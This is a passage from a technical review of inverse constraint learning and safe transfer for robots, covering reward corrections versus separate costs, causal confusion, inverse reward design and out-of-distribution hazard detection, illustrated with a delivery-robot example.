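$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under $\pi$.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the multiplier $\lambda$ and the cost $c$ appear only as a product, so a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. They prove that the learner can search for the product directly if the candidate costs form a convex cone, which here means that every non-negative multiple of a candidate is also a candidate. The learner then only has to infer a correction to the known reward,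 which is a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem with two nested levels instead of three.

The condition rules out a network with outputs between 0 and 1, which earlier methods used. Hugessen and colleagues set no upper limit on costs, discourage negative ones, and penalise any cost assigned to the expert's steps.

The method was tested on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on position, and compared with MECL, a version of the neural method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The two measures were the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. The full method was significantly better than MECL on all four summary statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations. On HalfCheetah, both methods were also tested with sets of demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent broke the constraint. Both kept violations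 near zero, and the full method's advantage in reward was significant only at 20 per cent.

The two methods used different algorithms, SAC and PPO, to train their policies, so the simpler optimisation may not explain the whole improvement. Hugessen and colleagues therefore don't claim that the simpler optimisation is always better. The results still show that a learner can perform well in the source task without a separate multiplier.

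In one driving test, the balance between reward and penalty strongly affected how a simulated car drove. In *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, the car was rewarded for speed and learned from an expert to stay in its lane. On a large loop, it spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a car trained on speed alone. Cars trained on a hand-designed reward, or on a reward inferred entirely from the expert, stayed in their lane more but hardly moved forward.

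### How a higher reward cancels the correction

Yue and colleagues show that a reward correction can explain the expert's behavior perfectly and still fail in the target task. In their example, an unsafe path earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 lowers the unsafe path's value to 0.5, so the learner also takes the safe path. In the target task, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe path 0.5. The same correction lowers the unsafe path's value only to 1.0, so the learner takes it.

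They also give the example of a grid of ten cells in which the shortest path to a goal crosses a forbidden cell. The goal is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and the correction for the forbidden cell is −3. Where the two paths split, the detour is worth more than the short path (2.4 against 1.9). In the target task, the goal is worth 20 and moves from some cells are partly random. The short path is then worth more than the detour (6.8 against 4.0).

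The higher reward would have made the correction fail even without the randomness. If the goal is worth $R$, the short path is worth $0.49R-3$ and the detour about $0.24R$, so the correction fails once $R$ exceeds about 12, when the short path becomes worth more than the detour. Their Theorem 5.3 generalises this to changes in both reward and dynamics. The correction fails when the new task raises the value of an unsafe action, relative to every alternative, by more than the margin that had kept the agent from choosing it.

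No reward can outweigh a hard constraint. But the safety guarantee for transferred costs (Lemma 5.2) covers only actions that would yield more reward than the expert's in both tasks, and Yue and colleagues assume at least one such action exists.

The proof also assumes that the learned cost is on the action itself, but a learner can explain why the expert avoids route A by putting all the cost on the puddle and none on the turn into the corridor. If the same turn leads to an open stairwell in the target task, the learned cost doesn't prevent the robot from making the turn.

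A hard constraint also makes spurious hazards permanent. If the learner wrongly gives the storeroom a correction of −1, a parcel worth 5 still makes the trip worthwhile. If the learner instead marks the storeroom as forbidden, the robot will never deliver the parcel, however much it is worth.

### Tests on new rewards and dynamics

Yue and colleagues compared reward corrections with separately learned costs in four 7-by-7 gridworlds. The agent moved at random 5 per cent of the time in the source tasks and 10 per cent in the target tasks. Reaching the goal earned 1 in every source task and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four target tasks. The corrections led to unsafe policies in the target tasks. With the separately learned costs, violations fell to zero and reward approached the expert's.

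These tests favour the argument, because every target reward was at least twice the source reward. A test on HalfCheetah raised rewards by only 10 per cent, but also added noise to the robot's observations. The correction again failed to keep the robot safe, and the separate cost transferred better. The noise may have contributed to the failure, so the result doesn't show that a 10 per cent increase alone is enough to make a correction fail.

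The separate constraint takes longer to learn than a correction because the learner has to work out whether each action the expert avoided would have earned more than the expert's own. The theoretical upper bounds on the number of samples differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, ignoring other constants. This is about 11 at the gridworlds' discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 at 0.99. The real difference may be smaller because these are only upper bounds, but the corrections did converge faster in the source gridworlds.

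A constraint that forbids everything except the expert's path would also be safe, so Yue and colleagues examine how much performance a transferred cost function can sacrifice. The proof of their Theorem 5.7 bounds the loss by

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\Big(d_1\sin\theta_{\max}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\sigma_R}\Big)^2}{2\eta}.$$

Here $d_1$ is the error in the learned cost, and $\theta_{\max}$ is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees that measures how much the dynamics differ. $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss that the learned cost would cause with the target reward but the source dynamics, and $\sigma_R$ and $\eta$ are constants. (The derivation leaves out the target task's multiplier, which should scale $d_1$.) If the dynamics are the same, the first term disappears. A cost function with a small error can therefore tolerate a larger change in dynamics.

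The theorem assumes that the true constraint is the same in both tasks and that the agent explores enough to keep visiting every permitted state. The constant $\eta$ is the weight on exploration, times the smallest share of time spent in any permitted state, times $(1-\gamma)^2$. If the weight is 0.1, the share is 0.001 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $\eta$ is one millionth. Even if $d_1=0.1$, $\theta_{\max}=6^\circ$ and $\varepsilon_1=0$, the bound on the loss is about 55 per step, which is useless if no step earns more than 1. The theorem shows what makes transfer harder, but it can't certify a constraint for a building like this.

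### What a soft constraint loses

Under a soft constraint, the exact size of each cost matters, so a change in dynamics can make even a separately learned cost fail. Yue and colleagues give an example in which a path crosses a cell with a true cost of 1. If we ignore discounting, the limit is 0.8 and the learner has inferred a cost of 0.85. Both costs exceed the limit, so the learner correctly rejects the path. In the target task, a tenth of the moves towards the cell lead elsewhere. The true expected cost falls to 0.9, which is still over the limit, but the learned estimate falls to 0.765, which is under it, so the agent takes the path.

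A separate cost is still robust to changes in reward, because a larger reward doesn't alter the expected cost of a given policy. In a gridworld with a limit of 0.015, Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction produced safe policies up to a reward of 1.4 and unsafe ones from 1.6, while the learned cost produced safe policies throughout.

In the paper that introduced CoCoRL, Lindner and colleagues identify a more basic problem with penalties. Their Proposition 1 states that in some CMDPs, every reward that makes the expert optimal also makes some unsafe policy optimal. This is because a CMDP may have only stochastic optimal policies, whereas a problem without constraints always has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

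The delivery robot with a limit of 0.1, for example, does best by taking A on one trip in ten. Only a penalty of exactly 2 on A makes this mixture optimal, because both routes are then worth 8. But always taking A is then optimal too, and that breaks the limit. Hugessen and colleagues write that a known optimal multiplier lets an ordinary reinforcement learner solve the constrained problem exactly. In this example, the learner also needs some way to choose the safe policy from those that the penalty makes equally good.

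By Proposition 2, a single penalty may fail to explain experts in two tasks, even if they obey the same constraint. Suppose A is worth 13 in the second task and B is still worth 8. If the expert again takes A one time in ten, the penalty on A must be exactly 5, whereas the first task required a penalty of 2.

Kim and colleagues reply that the learner can scale the same constraint differently for each task. It keeps a cost of 1 on A and multiplies it by 2 in the first task and by 5 in the second. This avoids the problem in Proposition 2 but not the one in Proposition 1, because taking A every time is still optimal in both penalised tasks. The robot must therefore keep the limit as well as the cost.

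The CoCoRL experiments included a baseline that knew each task's reward and learned only a shared penalty. This baseline resembles Hugessen and colleagues' correction and was also unsafe in the gridworlds, even when the task stayed the same. Those gridworlds limited how often the agent could visit certain cells, a kind of constraint that penalties represent badly.

In the driving simulation, crashes also reduced the reward, and policies trained with inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided them. But the policies ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as those on speed and distance to other cars. Violations became much more common when the car had a new destination. Lindner and colleagues think this is because the penalty was no longer the right size.

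### Learning a penalty and reusing it as a constraint

A learner can infer a correction in the source task and treat it as a constraint in the target task. Hugessen and colleagues recommend this, with a new multiplier for each task, and say it doesn't reduce transferability. In Yue and colleagues' two-path example, the learner would convert the correction of −1.5 into a cost of 1.5 with a limit of 0. The unsafe path would then stay forbidden however large its reward. The gridworld tests kept the correction as a fixed part of the reward, so their results don't refute this proposal.

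The conversion works only if the correction marks what is forbidden. A bonus of 3 for route B explains the expert's choice as well as a penalty of 3 on A, but it gives a robot in another building no reason to avoid water. It therefore matters that Hugessen and colleagues discourage negative costs. A neural network may also give small positive costs to safe steps. A limit of 0 would forbid those steps, so the learner has to choose a suitable limit above 0. Hugessen and colleagues' benchmarks didn't test the conversion in a new task.

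Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, do test a version of it. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), doesn't need to know the expert's reward. It first infers one overall reward $r$ from the demonstrations and then splits it into

$$r=r_p+r_c,$$

where $r_p$ is the task reward and $r_c$ is the remainder. An engineer chooses the features that $r_p$ may use, such as the distance to the goal. TCL uses them to explain as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, by making a policy that follows $r_p$ choose actions as similar as it can to those of a policy that follows $r$. It treats $-r_c$ as the cost.

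In a new task, TCL drops $r_p$, adds the new task's reward and adjusts a new multiplier. It sets the cost limit for each step to the highest cost of any demonstrated step, so that small costs on demonstrated steps don't rule out the expert's own behaviour.

Jang and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which a tray had to carry an object without tilting it more than 15 degrees. They gave the learner 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested 6,000 combinations of object, start and goal. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of cases. With two new objects, its success rate was up to 72 per cent higher than that of the next best method, ICRL. Several methods did about as well as TCL on familiar starts and goals, but their success rates fell sharply with the new objects. The study did not include an agent without a constraint for comparison, so it is unclear whether the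 drop is negative transfer.

In 100 simulated reaching tasks, the constraint learned by TCL had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints correlated strongly with it. This supports the paper's explanation that the other constraints had retained parts of the source task.

On a real Panda robot arm, TCL learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the arm then carried a T-shaped one without large tilts. The demonstrations came from a policy trained for six hours, and TCL then trained on the robot for two hours. In another test, the arm moved a ball along a new curved wall while keeping the required distance, using a constraint and policy learned in simulation. These trials show that TCL can work on a physical robot, but Jang and colleagues measured its advantage over other methods only in simulation.

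TCL depends on the engineer's choice of task features. Suppose the expert avoids a dry corridor because of noise, and the features for $r_p$ include only arrival time. The task reward can't explain the detour, so TCL puts the avoidance into $r_c$ and creates a spurious hazard. If the engineer includes wetness among the task features, TCL may put the danger of wet floors into $r_p$, discard it with the old task, and so miss a real hazard.

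### When each form transfers

A fixed penalty is safe as long as it is larger than the extra reward any unsafe action earns over the best safe alternative. The robot that subtracts 3 for water will avoid a wet route worth 10 when the dry route is worth 8, but will take it when the dry route is worth 6.

An engineer who knows that no wet route can gain more than 100 could multiply the robot's corrections by 34, which raises the penalty for water to 102. This would enforce a hard constraint in every such task, but it would also make the learner's errors 34 times larger. A mistaken correction of −0.2 for the storeroom would become −6.8 and outweigh a parcel worth 5.

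A separate hard constraint transfers across any change in reward, as long as it assigns costs to the right states and actions and these occur in the target task. A soft constraint can too, but the robot must transfer the limit along with the costs and keep both on the same scale. If the new floors are more slippery, the robot must also check whether the costs are accurate enough to keep it within the limit.

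## Whether more data helps when the learner has picked the wrong features

If a delivery robot has learned to avoid yellow signs instead of wet floors, its safety constraint will fail in a new building, even if it is a hard constraint kept separate from the reward. More data can correct this causal confusion only if some of it comes from places where signs and water occur separately.

### Why more of the same data changes nothing

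A floor can be wet or dry and can have a sign or not, which gives four combinations.

| | Wet floor | Dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | The expert avoids this floor. Both rules forbid it. | Absent from the source building. Only the rule against signs forbids it. |
| **No sign** | Absent from the source building. Only the rule against water forbids it. | The expert drives here. Both rules allow it. |

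All the recordings come from the two combinations on which the rules agree, so both rules give any recorded trip the same probability. If that probability is $p_i$ for trip $i$, then $n$ trips multiply the odds between the rules by

$$\frac{p_1p_2\cdots p_n}{p_1p_2\cdots p_n}=1,$$

whether $n$ is ten or ten million. Setting some recordings aside as a test doesn't help, because both rules predict those equally well too.

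If the expert never breaks the constraint, seeing it pass a sign on a dry floor once eliminates the rule against signs. An unmarked puddle is almost as informative. Suppose the robot starts with the earlier 10 per cent probability for each rule and then falls in such a puddle. There is now a 90 per cent chance that only water is dangerous and a 10 per cent chance that signs are too. Water now explains why the expert avoided route A, so the robot has little reason to suspect the sign.

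A robot that doesn't reason this way may add water to its list of forbidden things but keep avoiding signs, so it never finds out that signs are harmless. Its own experience can therefore correct a missed hazard, after it falls, while leaving the spurious one in place.

Correlations in real data are often imperfect. Suppose that in 2 per cent of recorded encounters the expert drives past a sign on a dry floor. A rule to avoid signs is then wrong but still predicts what the expert does in 98 per cent of encounters, and ten times as many recordings with the same mixture won't change that percentage. A neural network may also learn the wrong rule first, because a yellow sign is easier to detect in a camera image than a film of water.

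### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the founding study. It concerns behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions without learning a reward or a constraint. In the paper's example, two cars learn to brake from recordings of a human driver. One car's camera shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other car's view of the dashboard is covered. Both learn to predict the recorded actions well, but the car with the light in view learns to brake only when the light is on, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians.

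De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks by showing some learners the expert's previous action. All the learners had almost no error on expert data they hadn't trained on. But those shown the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's moves better.

The paper also cites a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Giving the learner a history of the car's positions improved its predictions, but the car drove about half as far as it did without the history and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

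"More information" here means more inputs, not more demonstrations. Extra demonstrations did help in some of the tasks, probably because the recordings included some cases where the expert's next action differed from the previous one, although the two usually matched.

The brake light misleads the car as soon as the car drives itself, because its own braking now controls the light. The sign causes no such trouble in the source building. A robot that avoids signs and a robot that avoids water both take route B there and earn 8, so an engineer who tests the robot in that building won't notice anything wrong.

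### Finding out which features the expert used

In their remedy, De Haan and colleagues treat each feature as either a cause of the expert's actions or irrelevant. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, so the sign and the water give four. They train one network to imitate the expert under all of these sets by hiding a random selection of features and including in the input which ones are hidden.

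The learner then looks for the right set of features. It can find the states where the policies from different sets disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. It can also run the policies and favour the sets whose policies earn the most reward. It doesn't have to test every set, because it estimates a separate score for each feature.

In two control tasks, this identified the correct causes. Running the policies took tens of episodes, while the imitation method GAIL needed about 1,500 to do as well on one of the tasks. The researchers didn't test GAIL on the other. Running the policies also improved performance in three Atari games, where GAIL did no better than chance. Asking the expert didn't help in those games, and de Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

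Running the policies in the source building would not help the delivery robot distinguish them, because they earn the same reward there. The robot would have to run them in a building where signs and water don't always appear together.

The method also needs each feature to be separate from the others. When de Haan and colleagues mixed together the inputs of one task, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

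*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out further limits of the method, which considers exponentially many sets of causes, needs access to the environment, and had been demonstrated in simplified environments with a deliberately added nuisance feature. The paper's alternative uses only recordings, but it assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action, which is like telling the delivery robot in advance that signs don't matter.

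*GABRIL* (2025) instead guides imitation with records of where people look. Gaze might not help with the sign, since a driver may look at it for its warning about water.

### Rewards learned from preferences

Causal confusion also affects learned rewards. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot trajectories. The comparisons were labelled using a known true reward, and the learner could observe everything that reward depended on. The table shows the share of new comparisons that the learned reward predicted correctly, then the success rates of robots trained on the learned and true rewards, averaged over three runs.

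| Task | Correct comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the unsuccessful policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the failures came from the rewards, not from policy training. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

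In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front. The learner therefore rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. The spoon's position was relevant, but the learner had inferred the wrong relationship between position and reward. Removing irrelevant features greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on this one.

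A constraint could fail in the same way even if an engineer had chosen the right feature. If every open edge in the source building was on the robot's left, the robot might learn that moving right is always safer and drive off an edge on its right in a new building.

Hiding a relevant feature also reduced success. When the learner couldn't observe the food, only 4 per cent of feeding attempts succeeded, compared with 97 per cent when it could. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the learner needed that information only to work out the reward. Similarly, a delivery robot that can't sense water might have to learn its constraint from signs, even if it could avoid wet floors by keeping to a known route.

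In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested whether better questions would help. In one task, an agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Since the agent stops at its goal in successful trips, the learner may reward still water instead of reaching the goal.

Their method chooses the trip whose ranking should reveal most about the reward, then asks a person to place it in an ordered list of earlier trips. Each placement implies many comparisons. Over five runs per task, the method had the highest average return in five of six tasks, though the authors describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Another method, which chose individual comparisons for their expected information, did worse on average than standard preference learning in four of the six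 tasks. The methods differed mainly in how many of their five runs ended up rewarding the wrong feature.

### From policies and rewards to constraints

Neither these experiments nor those on the remedies below tested constraint learning. Their relevance is inferred from the similarity of the tasks. A constraint network has to separate the expert's steps from those of a learner that earns more reward, and in the source building the sign separates them as well as the water does.

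But mistakes in a reward and in a constraint have different effects. A robot trained on a learned reward tends towards behaviour that the reward overrates, such as spinning its arm. A robot with a learned constraint similarly tends to take high-reward routes through hazards that the constraint missed, but it avoids spurious hazards. The results of Tien and colleagues are therefore better evidence about missed hazards than about over-conservatism.

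### Randomising the start

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find irrelevant features without asking the expert questions or knowing its reward. An engineer sets the starting state of each demonstration at random, so that every combination can occur. For each feature, the learner checks whether any variable in the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's next few actions. If none is, the learner hides the feature from the policy.

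For the delivery robot, the engineer could wet the floor on half the trips and put out the sign on a separately chosen half. The expert's actions would then depend on wetness but not on the sign, so the learner would drop the sign from its features. If a caretaker put up a sign every time the engineer wet the floor, wetness would be related to both the sign and the expert's actions, and the learner would keep the sign.

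Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely never hides a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes that causal relationships don't change over time, that the expert uses only features that reflect the true state and reacts within a fixed number of steps, and that the probabilities vary continuously.

The guarantee covers the features the expert uses, whether or not they indicate the real danger. If the expert can't see water well and relies on signs, the learner will keep the sign as an input and may hide the water from the policy. A robot with that policy could drive into a puddle that has no sign.

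The experiments covered balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm, with the expert's previous action shown in a corner of the image. The method did much better than ordinary behavioural cloning. It came close to matching a version with the misleading corner covered by hand, although a gap remained on the arm task. Pfrommer and colleagues think this is because their image encoder hadn't fully separated the features.

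### Using rare cases more often

If the recordings include a few steps with a sign on a dry floor, the learner can train on those steps more often. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) train several estimates of how good each action is. They then train more often on recorded steps where the estimates disagree or the prediction error is large.

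If 2 per cent of the recordings show a sign on a dry floor, a random batch of 100 contains about two of them. Making the learner 20 times as likely to draw each of these recordings as any other raises that number to about 29. No sampling method can help if none of the recordings show a sign on a dry floor.

In a simulated traffic task, a car could rely on a flashing tile that was correct for 98 per cent of the data. With ordinary sampling, it needed four times as many training steps as a car that never saw the tile. Sampling by disagreement removed most of the delay. In a maze task, the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 recordings and at a random location in 200. Active sampling matched ordinary sampling's best score with half the training. The final scores were similar, so the main benefit in both tasks was faster training.

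In the racing game Enduro, active sampling also raised the final score by about 40 per cent. Active sampling with 70 per cent of the data did better than ordinary sampling with all of it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve the confusion if the data stay skewed. They also found that displaying the previous action caused confusion in only a few of the 20 Atari games they tested.

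### Generating the missing cases

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, generate cases that break the correlation. Their method replaces one feature of a recorded state with its value from another state that differs as much as possible in that feature and as little as possible in the others. A learned model predicts the reward and the next state, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and generated data.

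The method assumes that an unobserved common cause produces the correlation. For example, the time of day may make bright light and heavy traffic occur together. Ding and colleagues prove that, in some problems with $T$ steps that each earn at most 1, preparing for changes in that cause earns at least $T/8$ more reward in the worst case than standard robust reinforcement learning. They don't prove that the advantage is typical.

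Ding and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated driving and manipulation tasks. They scaled the scores so that an ordinary SAC agent scored 1 in its training environment. When the correlations changed, their method scored between 0.61 and 1.04, while SAC scored between 0.08 and 0.81. An active-sampling method scored below 0.5 in six of the eight tasks, which may be because it can only reuse cases the agent has encountered, while Ding and colleagues' method creates new ones.

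For the delivery robot, the method could create an example of a dry floor with a sign, but it would still have to predict whether the robot falls there. The data from the source building includes signs only on wet floors, so a model trained only on that data might predict a fall. The method penalises models that use many features, which favours using either the sign or the water rather than both, but the penalty doesn't identify the correct one.

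Replacing features can also break real causal relationships. Altering more than 80 per cent of the training data made the policy too conservative, and it performed badly even in the original environment. The researchers tested the method only on states described by a small set of numbers, not on camera images.

### Learning what stays the same

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) learns a reward from separate representations of the dynamics, such as friction, and the goal, such as a target speed. Training gives expert states similar dynamics representations if they share the same dynamics and stage of the task, even when their goals differ. It also gives them similar goal representations if they share the same goal and stage, even when their dynamics differ. The target task combines dynamics and a goal that have each appeared in the source tasks but never together.

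The learner needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, as well as some expert states from the target task. With 20 per cent of the states from one target demonstration, the method achieved 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return on four simulated robots, compared with 89 to 92 per cent for the best competing method on each robot. On one robot, the new method's return fell to 53 per cent of the expert's with half as many target states and to 4 per cent with none.

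This approach could help keep a learned constraint from depending on the source task's destination. It wouldn't separate signs from water if every slippery building in the source data had signs, because both could become part of the dynamics representation. That would require source buildings where signs and water vary independently, and a learner with demonstrations from those buildings could tell the two rules apart without this method.

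## Whether a learned constraint can warn of hazards the source task lacked

A few well-chosen demonstrations can teach the delivery robot that water is dangerous and signs are harmless, but they contain no information about the open stairwell in the next building. In the source building, no expert gave up reward to avoid a stairwell and no robot fell down one. Whether the robot stops at the edge therefore depends on how its constraint treats places the data don't cover.

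### Three stairwells

The data may not cover the stairwell for one of three reasons.

1. The source building had no stairwell.
2. It had one, at the end of a corridor that the expert never had a reason to use.
3. The robot's camera can't tell a stairwell from a black rubber mat, and the expert drove over such mats every day.

The table shows what a robot does in each case under the four views on what to carry over.

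| Carried over | 1. No stairwell | 2. No reason to approach | 3. Looks like a mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only behaviour shown to be safe | Stops, if a feature records edges | Stops, if a feature records edges | Drives on |
| Only what the expert gave up reward to avoid | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| A failure predictor | Unpredictable | Stops, if it has fallen there | Drives on, if stairwells are rare |
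| The uncertainty | Stops, if edges are suspect enough | Stops, if edges are suspect enough | Drives on |

On the first view, the robot stays away from edges because every expert's total for that feature is 0. For the same reason, it will not cross a lift threshold or a new kind of carpet, so it fails every delivery that requires crossing one. On the second view, the robot loses no deliveries by avoiding harmless new features, but the constraint gives it no protection from new hazards.

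A failure predictor can cover the second stairwell if the robot explored that corridor and fell. An engineer could also add a stairwell to a simulation, but an engineer who thinks of stairwells could write the rule by hand. In the third case, suppose one black patch in 50 is a stairwell. An accurate critic then puts the risk of driving on at 0.02, well below the threshold of 0.1 that SQRL used.

On the fourth view, a learner that uses Bayesian constraint inference keeps whatever probability it started with. If it gives a rule against edges a probability of 5 per cent and a fall means a loss of 500, the expected loss is 25. That is more than the delivery's value of 10, so the robot stops. It also stops at the new carpet if it gave a rule against carpets the same probability and the same possible loss. The source data don't distinguish edges from carpets, so the knowledge that edges are worse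 has to come from somewhere else.

### A reward as evidence about one environment

Hand-written rewards have the same gap. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it.

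Their remedy is to treat the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about what the engineer wants in the environment she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour she truly values there. Let $w^*$ be the true weights on the features and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment. Then

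$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi},\qquad
P(w^*\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*),$$

where $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards and $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the first expression over every proxy she could have written.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is 0 for every possible proxy. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the numerator or on $\tilde Z$, and if the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its probabilities don't change. The weight on grass does affect behaviour in training, so the robot learns something about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates for the true reward can differ from the proxies available to the designer. The robot can therefore consider a penalty for lava even if the engineer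 could not include one in the proxy.

Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly is usually impossible because it requires solving a planning problem for every proxy. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute how the proxy would make the robot behave in training, treat that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. Under this approximation, a written reward provides no more information about lava than a set of demonstrations would.

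### Planning for the worst candidate

Uncertainty about lava doesn't by itself make the robot careful. If lava is as likely to earn a bonus as a penalty of the same size, the two cancel out, and a robot that maximises average reward ignores the lava. The robot needs a pessimistic rule, as DIAL does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible reward weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

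The robot can look for the worst case over a whole route or at each step. In their tests, the step-by-step version was much more robust. They think this is because a sample represents the possibilities only roughly, and the whole-route version needs a single set of weights that is right about every surface. For example, suppose the robot draws 20 sets of weights, each of which has an even chance of penalising each of five new surfaces. For every surface, it will almost certainly draw at least one set that penalises it, but it has only a 47 per cent chance of drawing a set that penalises all five. The step-by-step version is also more pessimistic, because it can assume a different reward at each step.

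Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since only differences between rewards matter. One option is to have all candidate reward functions assign the same value to the starting position, in which case a robot that is unsure about everything stays where it is. Another is to have them assign the same value to the average behaviour in training, so that the robot tries to behave as it would have there. The second option worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map and usually had a familiar route. A different reference point might work better in a building with no familiar route.

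The experiments used grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5 per cent of the area of the test maps. In the simplest condition, the robot had a feature for lava. In another, two sensors agreed about every surface in training, but during testing lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that follows the proxy literally may drive onto the lava. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise, just as the delivery robot could avoid both signs and water.

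In the harder conditions, the robot received 50 numbers per cell and no lava feature. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the engineer defined the proxy directly on those numbers. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the proxy depended on those labels. A robot that followed the proxy literally was then fairly likely to meet a lava cell labelled as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned on the labels and estimate how uncertain that match was.

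Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often robots entered lava, on test maps that contained nothing both new and harmless. The results therefore show that the robots missed fewer hazards, but not how many spurious hazards their caution creates. The researchers acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one, and they expect that having the robot ask its designer questions would solve this problem.

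### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A robot could also have a separate alarm for unfamiliar situations, an approach called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that meets a new type of obstacle.

If the stairwell in the source building was visible from the main corridor, it may appear in thousands of camera images, even though nobody ever drove into it. An alarm that checks only images would then treat the second stairwell as familiar. To detect that driving into it is unfamiliar, the alarm would have to check the place and the action together.

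One common alarm is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models have to agree where there is plenty of data, but elsewhere they may or may not differ. If all five models in an ensemble have learned to avoid yellow signs, they will agree that an unmarked puddle is safe. They will also agree about the third stairwell, because it produces the same input as a mat, and mats appeared thousands of times in their training data.

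A predictive model can also make an unfamiliar hazard look familiar and safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model to predict camera images of a simulated car but gave it no examples of the car entering one of the hazards. When the model predicted what would happen there, it showed the car jumping out of the hazard to a safe place. The predicted image looked familiar, so an alarm that checked only the predicted state would not have gone off.

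### How well disagreement finds an unseen hazard

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, therefore measures disagreement about each step, meaning a state together with an action. Each of $K$ models predicts a distribution $f_k$ over the next state, and the score is

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. On a slippery floor, all the models may predict the same wide range of outcomes. The two terms are then equal and the score is 0. On an unfamiliar floor, the models may make different predictions, so their mixture is wider than the predictions themselves and the score is positive.

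The method sets the alarm threshold using familiar trips that it kept out of training. For each trip, it finds the score that only 5 per cent of the steps exceed. With 100 trips, the threshold is the 96th lowest of these scores. If a new trip comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that no more than 5 per cent of its steps will trigger the alarm. This limits false alarms under familiar conditions but does not limit how many new hazards the alarm will miss. UNISafe then treats alarming steps as failures, identifies the states from which the robot could no longer avoid a failure, and overrides the robot's policy before it reaches them.

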